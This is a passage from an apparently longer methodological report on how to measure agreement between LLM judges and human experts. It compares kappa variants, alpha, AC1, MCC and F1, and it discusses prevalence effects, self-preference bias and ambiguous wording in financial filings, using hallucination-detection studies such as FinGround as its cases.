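One option is to calculate Cohen's kappa for every pair of experts and average the results. This works best when the same few people label every item, and it can reveal a pair that agrees poorly. Huang and colleagues recruited five experts, which gave ten pairs. When the experts judged whether two formulas had the same form, the average kappa was 0.76, but individual pairs ranged from 0.62 to 0.88.

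*Fleiss' kappa* gives one figure for the whole panel. Each item's score is the share of expert pairs that agree on its label. With three experts and a yes/no label, the score is 1 if they all agree and 1/3 if one dissents. The average of these scores is the observed agreement, and chance agreement is based on how often the panel as a whole used each label. Every item needs the same number of labels, but different people can label different items. *DeepSurvey* (2026), a study of a system that writes literature surveys, reports both Cohen's kappa averaged over pairs and Fleiss' kappa for the panel.

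*Krippendorff's alpha* equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected from the overall mix of labels. It allows missing labels, so it suits a project in which three experts label some items and only two label others. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) used it in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* to measure agreement among three people who labelled texts from 14 political science studies.

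Cohen's kappa normally treats every disagreement as equally serious, which makes little sense for graded scores. When Ben Yoash and colleagues scored answers about SEC filings from 0 to 2, confusing a 0 with a 2 was a worse mistake than confusing a 1 with a 2. *Weighted kappa* gives partial credit for near misses. In the common quadratic version, a gap of two grades counts four times as much as a gap of one.

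Weighting can change kappa a lot. Fleiss and colleagues calculated an unweighted kappa of 0.43 and a weighted kappa of 0.51 from the same invented data. Huang and colleagues used a judge to grade how much of a hidden law a model had recovered, on a five-point scale. The judge matched the experts' grade exactly on only 66.7% of items but was within one grade on 98.5%, and its quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.84. A weighted kappa is hard to interpret unless the researchers state the weights.

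Guo and colleagues report agreement of 0.83 among their three experts but do not name the coefficient. It could be Cohen's kappa averaged over pairs of experts, Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. These are usually close when raters use each label about equally often, so it probably matters more that it is unclear whether the researchers calculated the figure with two label categories or three.

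### Where "almost perfect" comes from

Researchers often translate kappa into words using a scale from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*:

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0–0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81–1 | Almost perfect |

On this scale, GPT-4o's agreement with the experts is "almost perfect", although the lower end of the confidence interval just reaches "substantial". Landis and Koch called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists sorted patients into four classes by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis. The neurologists agreed on 43% of the patients from Winnipeg and 48% of those from New Orleans, which gives kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30. The example did not test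 whether 0.81 was high enough for any practical purpose.

Other statisticians set different thresholds. Joseph Fleiss called any kappa above 0.75 excellent. Klaus Krippendorff, writing about alpha, required at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and allowed only tentative ones between 0.667 and 0.80. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in AI systems, reports a kappa of 0.76 between human raters. Landis and Koch would call that "substantial" and Fleiss would call it "excellent", but an alpha of the same size would support only tentative conclusions under Krippendorff's rule.

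A firm that uses a judge on filings could reasonably ignore all three scales, because a judge with an "almost perfect" kappa may still miss more hallucinated revenue figures than the firm can accept.

### Why 0.87 can exceed 0.83

The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 0.87 measures agreement with a consensus and the 0.83 measures agreement between individual experts. The choice of reference can make a large difference. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical studies, cites a judge that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority on only 51%. Agreement with at least one expert is a lenient test because it becomes easier to achieve as the experts disagree more with one another.

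GPT-4o's kappa of 0.87 should be compared with about 0.90, which a rough calculation gives as the kappa between a fourth expert of the same quality and the three experts' consensus. The calculation assumes that the experts' kappa of 0.83 also holds for the 200 examples, that their consensus was a majority vote, that 36% of the examples are hallucinated, and that the experts make mistakes independently and at the same rate. Under these assumptions, each expert is wrong on about 4% of items and the majority on only about 0.5%.

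In practice, experts often make the same mistakes on difficult items, and voting cannot remove those mistakes. A fourth expert would therefore probably score between 0.83 and 0.90. GPT-4o's 0.87 is in the middle of that range, so it seems to agree with the panel about as much as another expert would. Given the margin of error, it could also be slightly better or worse.

A fairer comparison measures the judge's agreement with each person separately, using the same items throughout. *ClinHallu* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) did this for a judge of medical AI models that answer questions about images. Two people with medical backgrounds labelled a tenth of the test set, marking whether each answer was correct and whether each of three reasoning stages contained a hallucination. *DeepSurvey* and *EUDAIMONIA* also averaged or pooled the judge's agreement with individual people.

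| Study and label | Kappa between people | Kappa between judge and individual people |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, correct answer | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Yang and colleagues, hallucination in what the model saw | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Yang and colleagues, hallucination in medical knowledge | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Yang and colleagues, hallucination in reasoning | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| *DeepSurvey*, quality of surveys | 0.70 | 0.65 |
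| *EUDAIMONIA*, violation of a rule | 0.76 | 0.71 |

In every row, the judge agrees with people slightly less than they agree with one another. The judge's figure in the first row is 0.87, the same as in FinGround. The human figure in that row is 0.92, so the judge seems good but a little less consistent than a person. In FinGround the human figure is 0.83, which can make the judge look better than the experts.

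Small gaps like these can easily be noise. The human figure in *EUDAIMONIA* comes from 90 comparisons, which gives a margin of error of about ±0.14, nearly three times the gap of 0.05. The study concludes that the judge agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. The data fit that conclusion, but they would also fit a noticeably worse judge.

*Judge's Verdict* (2025), which tests judges that compare answers with a reference answer, accounts for the variation among people. It adds the judge to a group of three people, calculates kappa for every pair, and divides the difference between the judge's average kappa and the human average by the standard deviation among the humans. If the human average were 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.03, a judge at 0.74 would be two standard deviations below it. With only three people, though, the standard deviation is a rough estimate.

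Even studies that collect the right labels can compare them unevenly. Huang and colleagues compare their judge's kappa with the experts' majority vote to the range of kappas between pairs of experts. The majority vote gives the judge an advantage, yet on the list of requirements the judge's kappa of 0.82 only just reaches the experts' range of 0.82 to 0.91. Huang and colleagues also report the judge's kappa with individual experts, which ran from 0.66 to 0.88 across the three tasks they tested. Those figures are more comparable to the range between pairs of experts.

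Guo and colleagues could make the fairer comparison without any new labelling. Their three experts labelled the 200 examples independently, so the existing labels are enough to compute a kappa for each pair of experts and for GPT-4o paired with each expert, all on the same items.

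## What an agreement figure leaves out

Two judges can have the same kappa and differ in ways that matter to a bank. One may raise false alarms while the other misses hallucinations, or one may do badly on one kind of claim and well on the rest. A judge can also agree with the experts because it makes the same mistakes they do. These problems remain even when testers collect labels carefully and calculate kappa correctly.

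### Rare hallucinations lower kappa

Kappa depends on how common hallucinations are, even if the number of disagreements stays the same. Each row below describes 200 hypothetical items with 12 disagreements, split evenly between misses and false alarms, so observed agreement is always 94%.

| Share hallucinated | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct passes | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
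| 50% | 94 | 6 | 6 | 94 | 94% | 0.88 |
| 20% | 34 | 6 | 6 | 154 | 85% | 0.81 |
| 5% | 4 | 6 | 6 | 184 | 40% | 0.37 |

Kappa falls because chance agreement rises, reaching 90.5% in the last row. Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990) called this effect a paradox in *High Agreement but Low Kappa*, an article on medical raters.

The judge in the last row has 94% raw agreement but found only 4 of the 10 hallucinated items, so its low kappa is fair and the 94% is misleading. A judge that never flags anything can get even higher raw agreement. In *Natural Language Inference as a Judge*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,872 reasons that small language models gave for credit decisions, and annotators found factual errors in 72. A judge that passed every reason would have agreed with the annotators on 96% of them, with a kappa of 0.

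Kappa's dependence on prevalence matters more when comparing kappas from different samples. In the reconstructed table for GPT-4o in FinGround, the judge catches 66 of 72 hallucinated items and passes 122 of 128 supported ones. If its recall and specificity stayed the same, its kappa would be 0.87 with 36% of items hallucinated, 0.84 with 20% and 0.63 with 5%. Its rating on Landis and Koch's scale would fall from "almost perfect" to the bottom of "substantial".

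A hallucination rate near 5% is realistic. Guo and colleagues report that an average of 4.1% of claims are still hallucinated after FinGround has corrected the answers. A firm that measured a kappa of 0.63 on such answers might have a judge just as good as one with a published kappa of 0.87. Kappa can also vary with the hallucination rate within a single test set. On FinHalu, 8.3% of regulatory claims and 28.4% of computational claims are hallucinated, so a judge with the same recall and specificity on both types would have a kappa of 0.73 on regulatory claims and 0.86 on computational claims.

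### The same kappa for opposite mistakes

Kappa also does not show which way a judge errs. In another example with 200 items, 72 are hallucinated, and the judge's 12 disagreements with the experts all go the same way.

| | All 12 are false alarms | All 12 are misses |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 86% | 100% |
| Recall | 100% | 83% |
| Kappa | 0.87 | 0.86 |

The first judge catches every hallucination but also flags 12 sound items, which reviewers must then reread, while the second flags no sound items but misses one hallucination in six. Their kappas differ by 0.01, which is far too small a difference to tell them apart, and with 76 hallucinated items instead of 72, the second judge's kappa would also round to 0.87.

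Kappa can even rise slightly when the disagreements lean one way. It is 0.870 if the 12 disagreements are split evenly between false alarms and misses, and 0.874 if all 12 are false alarms, because flagging more items brings the judge's flag rate closer to 50%, which lowers chance agreement. Feinstein and Cicchetti described a similar effect as their second paradox, in which raters who use a label at different rates can have a higher kappa than raters who use it equally often.

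If Guo and colleagues published the two-by-two table behind their 0.87, readers could see how the 12 disagreements split and use McNemar's test to check whether the split is too uneven to be chance. If a judge had no lean, 12 disagreements would still split 9 to 3 or more unevenly about 15% of the time, and 10 to 2 or more unevenly about 4% of the time, so only a split of at least 10 to 2 would be significant at the usual 5% level. A sample of 200 can therefore be too small to detect a moderate lean, even if it is large enough to estimate agreement.

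### Agreeing on the wrong label

Kappa compares two sets of labels, and both sets can be wrong. Mistakes that the experts and the judge share raise kappa. If each mislabels 5% of items, they will agree on 90.5% of items when their mistakes are independent, and on all of them when their mistakes are exactly the same.

Such mistakes are easy to make with filings. Harrow Tools reported net sales of $840 million, up from $800 million, and an answer might state that its existing business grew by 5%. Suppose that a footnote 60 pages later attributes $60 million of the sales to a company that Harrow bought during the year. Without that $60 million, sales fell by 2.5%. Experts and a judge who read only the main passage could all calculate 5% and accept the claim, and their agreement would count as evidence that the judge is reliable.

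Training can also lead a judge to make the same mistakes as the experts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that judges fine-tuned on human evaluations inherit the evaluators' biases and inconsistencies. If a firm trained a judge on its own analysts' labels and then tested it against the same analysts, repeating their mistakes would raise the judge's agreement score.

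A judge may also share the mistakes of the model that wrote the answer. The best evidence on this in finance is *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025). Nine analysts at a financial services company wrote and checked 160 business and finance questions with full reference answers, which took about an hour per question. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from an existing test. Six language models answered all 200 questions, and three people graded each of the 1,200 responses as correct, incorrect or unsure. Five of the models then judged the same responses.

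The researchers knew which questions each judge had answered correctly itself, so they could calculate kappa separately for those questions and the ones it got wrong. They also compared judges given no reference answer with judges given one written by a person.

| Judge | Had answered correctly: no reference | Had answered correctly: human reference | Had answered wrongly: no reference | Had answered wrongly: human reference |
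|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, the judges were of little use on questions they could not answer. Some of the drop in kappa could come from prevalence, since wrong responses are presumably more common on hard questions. But prevalence can't explain most of it, because a human reference raised GPT-4o's kappa from 0.16 to 0.81 on the same responses. Giving GPT-4o its own answer as the reference didn't help (0.13).

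A reference has to be correct, but a person need not have written it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' kappa was 0.69 when they used human references, 0.61 when they used GPT-4o's own answers, which people had checked, and 0.21 when they used references that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Unchecked references are risky, since the researchers found that 15 of the 40 answers GPT-4 had written for the existing test were wrong or badly reasoned.

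The gain from human references is partly built into the experiment. The graders used the same references as the judges and were instructed to grade as if they were correct. The judges' prompt also described the reference as always correct. Any error in a reference would therefore push both towards the same wrong verdict. At least one published reference contains errors. The collateral is worth $550,750,000 in the question, but the reference answer uses $550,744,248.99, and the follow-up answer divides $183,160,000 by $550,750,000 and gets 33.24% instead of 33.26%. These errors are too small to matter, but a larger one would have raised agreement. Krumdick and colleagues also excluded the 14% of responses on which the graders reached no clear verdict, which probably raised every kappa.

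A judge that checks claims against a filing has an advantage over one with no reference, because the filing contains many of the answers. The judge can look up Harrow's net sales, but to check the gross margin it has to know the formula, because the filing supplies only the inputs. A judge that would itself divide by cost of sales instead of net sales is likely to accept the incorrect 53.8%. FinGround's recalculation step supplies the missing reference in such cases. This is one reason to combine a judge with other checks, as *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) recommends for financial applications. Using a fixed formula avoids the risk that a person and a language model both misread a sentence, but wrong inputs will still produce a wrong result.

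### Judges that grade their own family

Krumdick and colleagues also found that models were, on average, more likely to accept a wrong response if they had written it themselves. The gap was largest when the judge had no reference or used its own answer as the reference, and a human reference narrowed it. Researchers call this *self-preference*, but a simpler explanation than favouritism is that judges miss more errors on questions they get wrong themselves. All of a model's own wrong responses are to such questions, whereas other models' wrong responses include many to questions it can answer. A judge with no favouritism would therefore still miss more of its own errors.

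Either explanation is a problem for a firm that uses one model both to write answers and to check them. Wu and colleagues at American Express found a related bias in judges of financial reasoning. They had three small models, from the Llama, Gemma and Phi families, assess 100 people in a public German credit dataset and give reasons for each decision. Two of the researchers labelled the reasons independently and consulted senior colleagues when they disagreed. They then used models from the same families to estimate the probability that each reason followed from the applicant's data. According to the study, models tended to rate mistaken reasons from their own family as more plausible than those from other families, and fine-tuning on labelled examples reduced this bias.

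The size of the self-preference bias is unknown. The study reports how p-values changed after fine-tuning, but not how many more errors a judge accepted from models in its own family. A higher p-value means weaker evidence of bias, not necessarily less bias. With only 72 factual errors divided among three families, weak evidence would be unsurprising even if the bias had not shrunk. The comparison also leaves out the Llama models, because they could hardly tell good reasons from bad ones before fine-tuning. The study gives firms a reason to test a financial judge for self-preference, but no figure they could use to correct for it.

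In FinGround's test, GPT-4o judged answers that it and GPT-3.5-Turbo had written, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation is "GPT-dependent". Any leniency GPT-4o showed towards its own answers would have lowered kappa by causing disagreements with the blind experts, who had no reason to share it. It could have inflated the 0.87 only if the same fluent wording also misled the experts. GPT-4o also had a recall of 95.9% on FinHalu, so having the evidence in the prompt seems to have prevented most of the harm from such leniency.

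GPT-4o would show less self-preference when judging answers from other companies' models, which would raise its agreement with experts, but unfamiliar phrasing could lower it, as seems to have happened with FinGround's small judge. A separate kappa for each model that writes answers would show whether agreement rises or falls.

### One figure for easy and hard items

A single kappa for a whole sample can hide weak agreement on part of it. In an example from outside finance, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM judges could apply seven yes/no safety criteria to chatbots' replies to messages that simulate psychosis. The majority verdict of three judges had an overall kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus. Kappa was 0.97 on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help, but only 0.34 on whether it embellished the user's delusion.

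It is easy to check whether a reply mentions a doctor, but what counts as embellishment is open to interpretation. Financial claims also range from easy to judge, such as copied figures, to harder, such as paraphrased risk warnings. All 12 of FinGround's disagreements involved hedges, restated figures or implied dates, so its agreement figure of 0.87 is also an average of easy and hard cases. FinGround's small judge has a recall of 90.2% overall but only 71.4% on wrong values within 5% of the true one, the errors that human readers are also most likely to miss.

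Pooling can also produce a positive kappa when kappa is zero in every group. Suppose 10 of 100 claims copied from tables are hallucinated, as are 60 of 100 calculated claims. A judge that passes every copied claim and flags every calculated one agrees with the experts on 150 of the 200 claims and has a kappa of 0.50. Within each group its kappa is 0, because it gives every claim the same label. Its labels reflect which kind of claim is wrong more often, but they don't distinguish wrong claims from right ones of the same kind.

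Krumdick and colleagues' results show a milder version of this. Without references, Yi 1.5 34B had an overall kappa of 0.38, but only 0.23 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.18 on the others. Some of its overall agreement presumably came from distinguishing easy questions from hard ones.

The choice of examples can also change the agreement figure. On all of FinHalu, GPT-4o had a precision of 94.1% and a recall of 95.9%. With about 20% of claims hallucinated, these imply agreement of 98% and a kappa of about 0.94. On the 200 examples, agreement was 94% and kappa was 0.87, so GPT-4o disagreed with the experts about three times as often. The 200 may have been harder than average, or they may have been whole answers, which offer several chances to disagree. Medical researchers call a related problem *spectrum bias*, in which a diagnostic test performs differently between clinics because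 their mix of patients differs.

The obvious remedy is to report results separately for each kind of item. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* argues that a judge's scores should be used as diagnostic evidence rather than as one aggregate result. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's true and false positive rates in its estimates of how well a model performs, and can use different rates for different groups of outputs.

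Reporting results separately for each criterion or type of claim requires a larger sample. Reese and colleagues had 448 judgments but only 64 per criterion, and they warn that the kappas for individual criteria could change with more data. Splitting 200 financial claims evenly among FinGround's six types would leave about 33 per type, perhaps 7 of them hallucinated. If the judge missed one more of those 7, its recall for that type would fall by 14 percentage points. Hallucinations can also be more common in some types than in others, and that difference alone changes kappa, so recall and specificity are easier to compare across types.

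### Replacements for kappa

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to kappa. The table below applies three of them to the earlier examples of 94% agreement, and to a useless judge that passes every item when 5% are hallucinated. Adjusted kappa and AC1 do not drop when one label is rare, but the Matthews correlation does.

| | Recall | Kappa | Adjusted kappa | AC1 | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
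| 50% hallucinated | 94% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 20% hallucinated | 85% | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 5% hallucinated | 40% | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| 5% hallucinated, judge flags nothing | 0% | 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 | Undefined |

Byrt, Bishop and Carlin (1993) introduced prevalence-adjusted kappa in *Bias, Prevalence and Kappa* and proposed reporting it alongside kappa. It sets chance agreement at 50% whatever the raters do, so for two labels it equals 2p_o − 1, where p_o is the proportion of matching labels. It therefore adds no information to that proportion, and it gives the useless judge a score of 0.90. Hoehler (2000) objected in *Bias and Prevalence Effects on Kappa Viewed in Terms of Sensitivity and Specificity* that such adjustments can greatly overstate reliability, and advised researchers to collect samples in which about half of the items have the trait. A developer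 can do this by adding hallucinated items, but the resulting kappa will describe the enriched sample, not the judge's normal workload.

Gwet (2008) proposed *AC1* in *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability and Its Variance in the Presence of High Agreement*. The idea is that raters guess only on difficult items, so kappa overestimates chance agreement when most items are easy. If π is the average share of items that the two raters flag, AC1 uses this formula:

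> AC1 = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_e = 2π(1 − π)

This chance term shrinks as hallucinations become rarer, whereas kappa's grows. In the table, AC1 rises from 0.88 to 0.93 as recall falls from 94% to 40%, and the useless judge gets the highest score. Vach and Gerke (2023) make this objection in *Gwet's AC1 Is Not a Substitute for Cohen's Kappa*. They show that AC1 can be well above zero when two sets of labels are unrelated, and they warn against applying Landis and Koch's verbal scale to it. AC1 may suit a study of whether two experts follow the same rule, but it is a poor choice for evaluating a judge meant to find rare errors.

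The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between two sets of yes/no labels. With the letters of the two-by-two table (a for hits, b for misses, c for false alarms and d for correct passes), it is:

> MCC = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for unrelated labels. If a judge gives every item the same label, the denominator is 0 and the MCC is undefined, though many programs report 0. Chicco and Jurman (2020) recommend the MCC in *The Advantages of the Matthews Correlation Coefficient (MCC) over F1 Score and Accuracy in Binary Classification Evaluation* because a classifier has to do well on both classes to score highly.

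The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) does expose judges that give nearly every item the same label, but so does kappa, and the two are identical when the judge and the experts flag the same number of items. MCC therefore also depends on prevalence, and Qiuming Zhu (2020) criticized it for this in *On the Performance of Matthews Correlation Coefficient (MCC) for Imbalanced Dataset*. For the reconstructed FinGround judge, MCC would fall from 0.87 to 0.66 as the hallucination rate fell from 36% to 5%. MCC also barely distinguishes false alarms from misses. It would be 0.88 if all 12 disagreements were false alarms and 0.87 if they were all misses.

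### F1 can reward a judge that does nothing

Many studies report F1 instead of an agreement coefficient. F1 ignores true negatives. If most cases are positive, a judge can score well by labeling every case positive.

*FinReflectKG* (Kumar, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) presents FinReflectKG-HalluBench, a test with 755 question-and-answer pairs based on the 10-K filings of 57 large American companies. The model Qwen3-235B wrote the pairs from the text of the filings and from *triplets*, short facts in subject–relation–object form that the same model had extracted. Nine in-house AI researchers and engineers with some finance experience labelled the answers, with one person per item. They marked 513 (68%) as grounded and 242 (32%) as hallucinated.

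Here the positive class is "grounded". A judge that labeled every answer "grounded" would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 68% and an F1 of 0.809. One real detector, which used natural language inference (testing whether one text follows from another), labeled 98% of the answers "grounded" and had the same F1 to three decimal places. It caught only 13 of the 242 hallucinated answers, and its Matthews correlation was 0.177.

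The best judge, Qwen3-235B itself, had an F1 of 0.863 and a Matthews correlation of 0.505. Kumar and colleagues chose a separate cut-off to maximise each figure, so the correlation at the cut-off used for F1 was at most 0.505. In one table that fits both figures, the judge accepted 485 grounded answers and flagged 28, and accepted 126 hallucinated answers and flagged 116. In other tables that fit, it flagged even fewer hallucinations. At the cut-off that gave it the best F1, the judge therefore caught at most about half of the hallucinations and perhaps only a third. With "hallucinated" as the positive class, its F1 would be between 0.49 and 0.60, and flagging every answer would score 0.49.

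F1 also understated how much the judge worsened when the researchers added the triplets to its prompt. F1 fell only from 0.863 to 0.818, while the Matthews correlation fell from 0.505 to 0.205. Some triplets contained wrong periods, values or entities, and the judge often followed them instead of the text. It changed its verdict on 113 answers, and 93 of those changes were for the worse.

The labels may make the judges look worse than they are. The labelling rule required both the text and the triplet to support an answer, so an annotator could reject an answer that the filing supported because the triplet behind it was wrong. A judge that saw only the text could not have detected that error. Each item had only one annotator, so nobody can measure how often annotators would have disagreed. Whether the judge was related to the model that wrote the answers seems to have mattered little. OpenAI's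 gpt-oss-120b, which had no part in writing them, had an F1 of 0.849 and a correlation of 0.493, almost as good as Qwen's results.

Tests by Krumdick and colleagues show the same gap between F1 and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Without references, Phi 4 had an F1 of 0.78 and a kappa of 0.27. Reese and colleagues chose kappa over F1 because they expected one label to dominate.

Cicchetti and Feinstein (1990) concluded in a companion article on their paradoxes that no single coefficient solves the problem, and recommended reporting agreement on each label separately. For a yes/no judge, these two figures are the F1 with "hallucinated" as the positive class and the F1 with "supported" as the positive class. The judge that found 4 of 10 hallucinations would score 40% on the first and 97% on the second, which makes its weakness clear. The two figures don't show whether a judge leans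 towards false alarms or misses. Readers can see that from the four counts of the two-by-two table, which also let them calculate kappa and all of its proposed replacements.

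## Hedges, restated figures and implied dates: where experts and judges disagree

The four counts show how often a judge errs in each direction, but to fix the errors, a developer also has to know what wording causes them. Of GPT-4o's 12 disagreements with the experts' consensus, Guo and colleagues attributed five to hedged language in risk disclosures, four to restated figures and three to implicit references to time. The researchers do not print these cases, so the examples below use Harrow Tools again.

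Twelve items are too few to rank the causes, since reclassifying one hedge as a restated figure would change the order. The counts also don't show how hard each construct is. Guo and colleagues do not report how many of the 200 examples contained a hedge, and five disagreements over hedges would be a poor result out of 10 but a good one out of 100.

### "Could" in a risk disclosure

Suppose that Harrow's annual report lists this among its risk factors:

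> A prolonged shortage of specialty steel could materially reduce our margins.

Harrow's filing mentions only a possible steel shortage, and a model writes, "Harrow faces steel shortages that could reduce its margins." Readers will mark the claim as supported if they take "faces" to mean "is exposed to", but as unsupported if they take it to mean that the shortages have begun.

An expert would know that companies write like this for legal protection. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, a company can avoid liability to investors for a forecast that turns out to be wrong if it labelled the forecast as forward-looking and added meaningful cautionary language. Risk factors supply much of that language. According to an article in Corporate Compliance Insights, companies often rely on detailed risk factors to defend against securities fraud claims, and most kept them long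 even after the SEC tried to reduce disclosure requirements in 2020. "Could" is therefore weak evidence of how likely a shortage is. An expert would accept a claim that presents the shortage as a risk and reject one that presents it as a forecast, such as "Harrow expects steel shortages".

That convention doesn't settle the meaning of "faces", and a company may use "could" for an event that has already happened. In 2023 a US appeals court let investors pursue a claim that Facebook had presented the misuse of users' data as a hypothetical risk when it had already happened. According to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate*, the stock exchange operator Nasdaq wants the SEC's rules to state that risk factors are forward-looking only. Before choosing a reading, a careful expert would search the rest of the filing for a shortage that had already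 begun.

### Two figures for the same year

Harrow's 2025 report gives net sales for 2024 as $800 million. Suppose the 2024 report gave them as $812 million. A model that answers "Harrow had net sales of $812 million in fiscal 2024" has copied the 2024 report correctly, but its answer contradicts the 2025 report. The choice of figure also affects the calculated growth rate, since 2025 sales of $840 million are 5.0% above the restated figure and 3.4% above the original.

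Under US accounting standards, a restatement corrects an error in financial statements a company has already issued. If the error is material, the company must announce on a Form 8-K that investors should no longer rely on the old statements, and it normally files corrected ones. It can correct a smaller error in the 2024 column of its next annual report. Past figures can also change without an error. If Harrow sold a major division, for example, it might have to move that division's sales to a separate line for every year shown.

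An expert calculating growth would use the latest figure because it is comparable with the 2025 figure, while an expert investigating what investors knew before the correction would use the original. When FinGround rewrites a claim that the judge has rejected, it always uses the most recent filing and flags the conflict. Because this happens after the judge's decision, it cannot prevent a false alarm, and it could replace a correct historical figure with one that nobody had at the time.

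### A date that the text leaves out

Suppose Harrow's report for the third quarter of 2025 contains the sentence "Orders rose 6%", and a model generates the claim "Harrow's orders rose 6% year on year in the third quarter." The claim is supported if the company was comparing the quarter with the third quarter of 2024, but not if it was comparing it with the second quarter of 2025. Since 2021, SEC rules have allowed companies to use either comparison when discussing their latest quarter.

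An expert would check the heading above the sentence and the columns of the nearest table. If neither gave the period, the expert would probably assume a comparison with the same quarter a year earlier, which removes seasonal effects. A judge that receives only the retrieved sentence has no heading or table, so it may label the claim unverifiable.

A pending SEC rule could make phrases such as "the prior period" harder to interpret. In May 2026, the SEC proposed letting public companies file half-yearly reports, on a new Form 10-S, instead of quarterly ones, according to the law firm GableGotwals' *Securities Client Alert A Summary of the SECs Avalanche of Regulatory Proposals* (2026). If the SEC adopts the rule, the phrase could mean three months in one company's report and six in another's.

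### The same wording in FinGround's own errors

Guo and colleagues also analysed the mistakes of FinGround's small judge, which learned from GPT-4o's labels. The same constructs appear there.

| | GPT-4o's disagreements with experts | Share of the small judge's false alarms | Share of the small judge's misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged language | 5 of 12 | 52% | Not listed |
| Restated figures | 4 of 12 | 31% | Not listed |
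| Implied dates | 3 of 12 | Not listed | 19% |

The small judge has a precision of 92.7% and a recall of 90.2%. If about 20% of FinHalu's claims are hallucinated, the judge would raise roughly 70 false alarms and miss about 95 hallucinations. About 36 of the false alarms would involve hedges and 21 would involve restated figures. About 18 of the misses would involve implied dates.

Most of the judge's measured false alarms depend on how the experts labelled debatable wording. If half of the false alarms on hedges and restated figures were counted as correct, the judge's precision would rise from 92.7% to about 96%. Its misses are less open to dispute. Of these, 38% are wrong values close to the true one, and 29% involve reasoning that combines several pieces of evidence.

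It is also unclear what counts as a hedge. Guo and colleagues illustrate the 52% with "approximately" and "roughly" in the main text, but with "may" and "could potentially" in the appendix. A judge can check "approximately $840 million" against a numerical tolerance, but "may" requires a different rule, about how much certainty a summary can add.

Results by type of claim don't reveal these problems. The small judge's F1, with "hallucinated" as the positive class, is lowest for numerical claims:

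| Claim type | F1 |
|---|---|
| Numerical | 88.1 |
| Comparative | 89.7 |
| Computational | 90.2 |
| Regulatory | 91.8 |
| Temporal | 92.3 |
| Entity-attribute, such as who holds a job | 95.6 |

A hedge can occur in any type of claim. Temporal claims score above the overall 91.4 even though implied dates cause almost a fifth of the misses, perhaps because a sales figure with no date is classed as a numerical claim rather than a temporal one. The differences between types are also less certain than they look. Only about 21 regulatory claims in FinHalu are hallucinated, so the margin of error for that type should be several times wider than the ±1.9 that Guo and colleagues report.

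More types might not help, since agreement between annotators fell below 0.70 when Guo and colleagues tried 12 types. A developer could instead keep the six types and add a separate tag for hedges, restated figures and implied dates.

### Less explicit wording, less agreement

People also disagree more when wording is less explicit. Li and Liu (2026) measured this in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, a study of invented numbers in financial summaries. They compared versions of Mistral-7B, a small language model, on 240 texts, a third of which were excerpts from real 10-K filings. The original model rarely invented a currency figure. After training on financial language, it did so in 82.5% of summaries, and after further training on financial questions and calculations, in 90.8%.

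Li and Liu sorted hallucinations into three levels by how hard they are to detect. Using written guidelines, two annotators independently labelled the summaries that four versions of the model produced from 50 texts, which gave 200 judgements per level. The researchers used the labels to test an automatic detector.

| Level | Example | Kappa between annotators | Confirmed hallucinations that the detector missed | Disputed items left out of the error rates |
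|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency figures | "USD 1.3 billion" | 0.883 | 1 of 88 (1.1%) | 8 |
| Bare magnitudes | "3.3 billion" | 0.657 | 34 of 73 (46.6%) | 24 |
| Implied claims | "remained stable" | 0.451 | 16 of 35 (45.7%) | 40 |

The agreement score of 0.883 is probably partly due to pooling the models' outputs, since the original model seldom invented currency figures and the financially trained versions usually did. But the drop to 0.451 is large, and the same two people produced both scores using the same guidelines.

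The detector uses rules, not an LLM, so its error rates can't show how well an LLM judge would do. It finds currency figures by looking for a currency marker next to a number. For implied claims, it looks for words such as "increased" or "stable" and checks whether the same word occurs in the source. It can therefore flag a faithful summary that replaces "rose" with "increased".

The detector also wrongly flagged 13.0% of the sound items for currency figures, 3.8% for bare magnitudes and 12.0% for implied claims. Most of the false alarms over currency figures and implied claims came from the original model restating its source faithfully. Li and Liu nevertheless call their rates for implied claims lower bounds. That can't be right for the original model, because the detector put its rate at 17.9% and Li and Liu believe the true rate is near zero.

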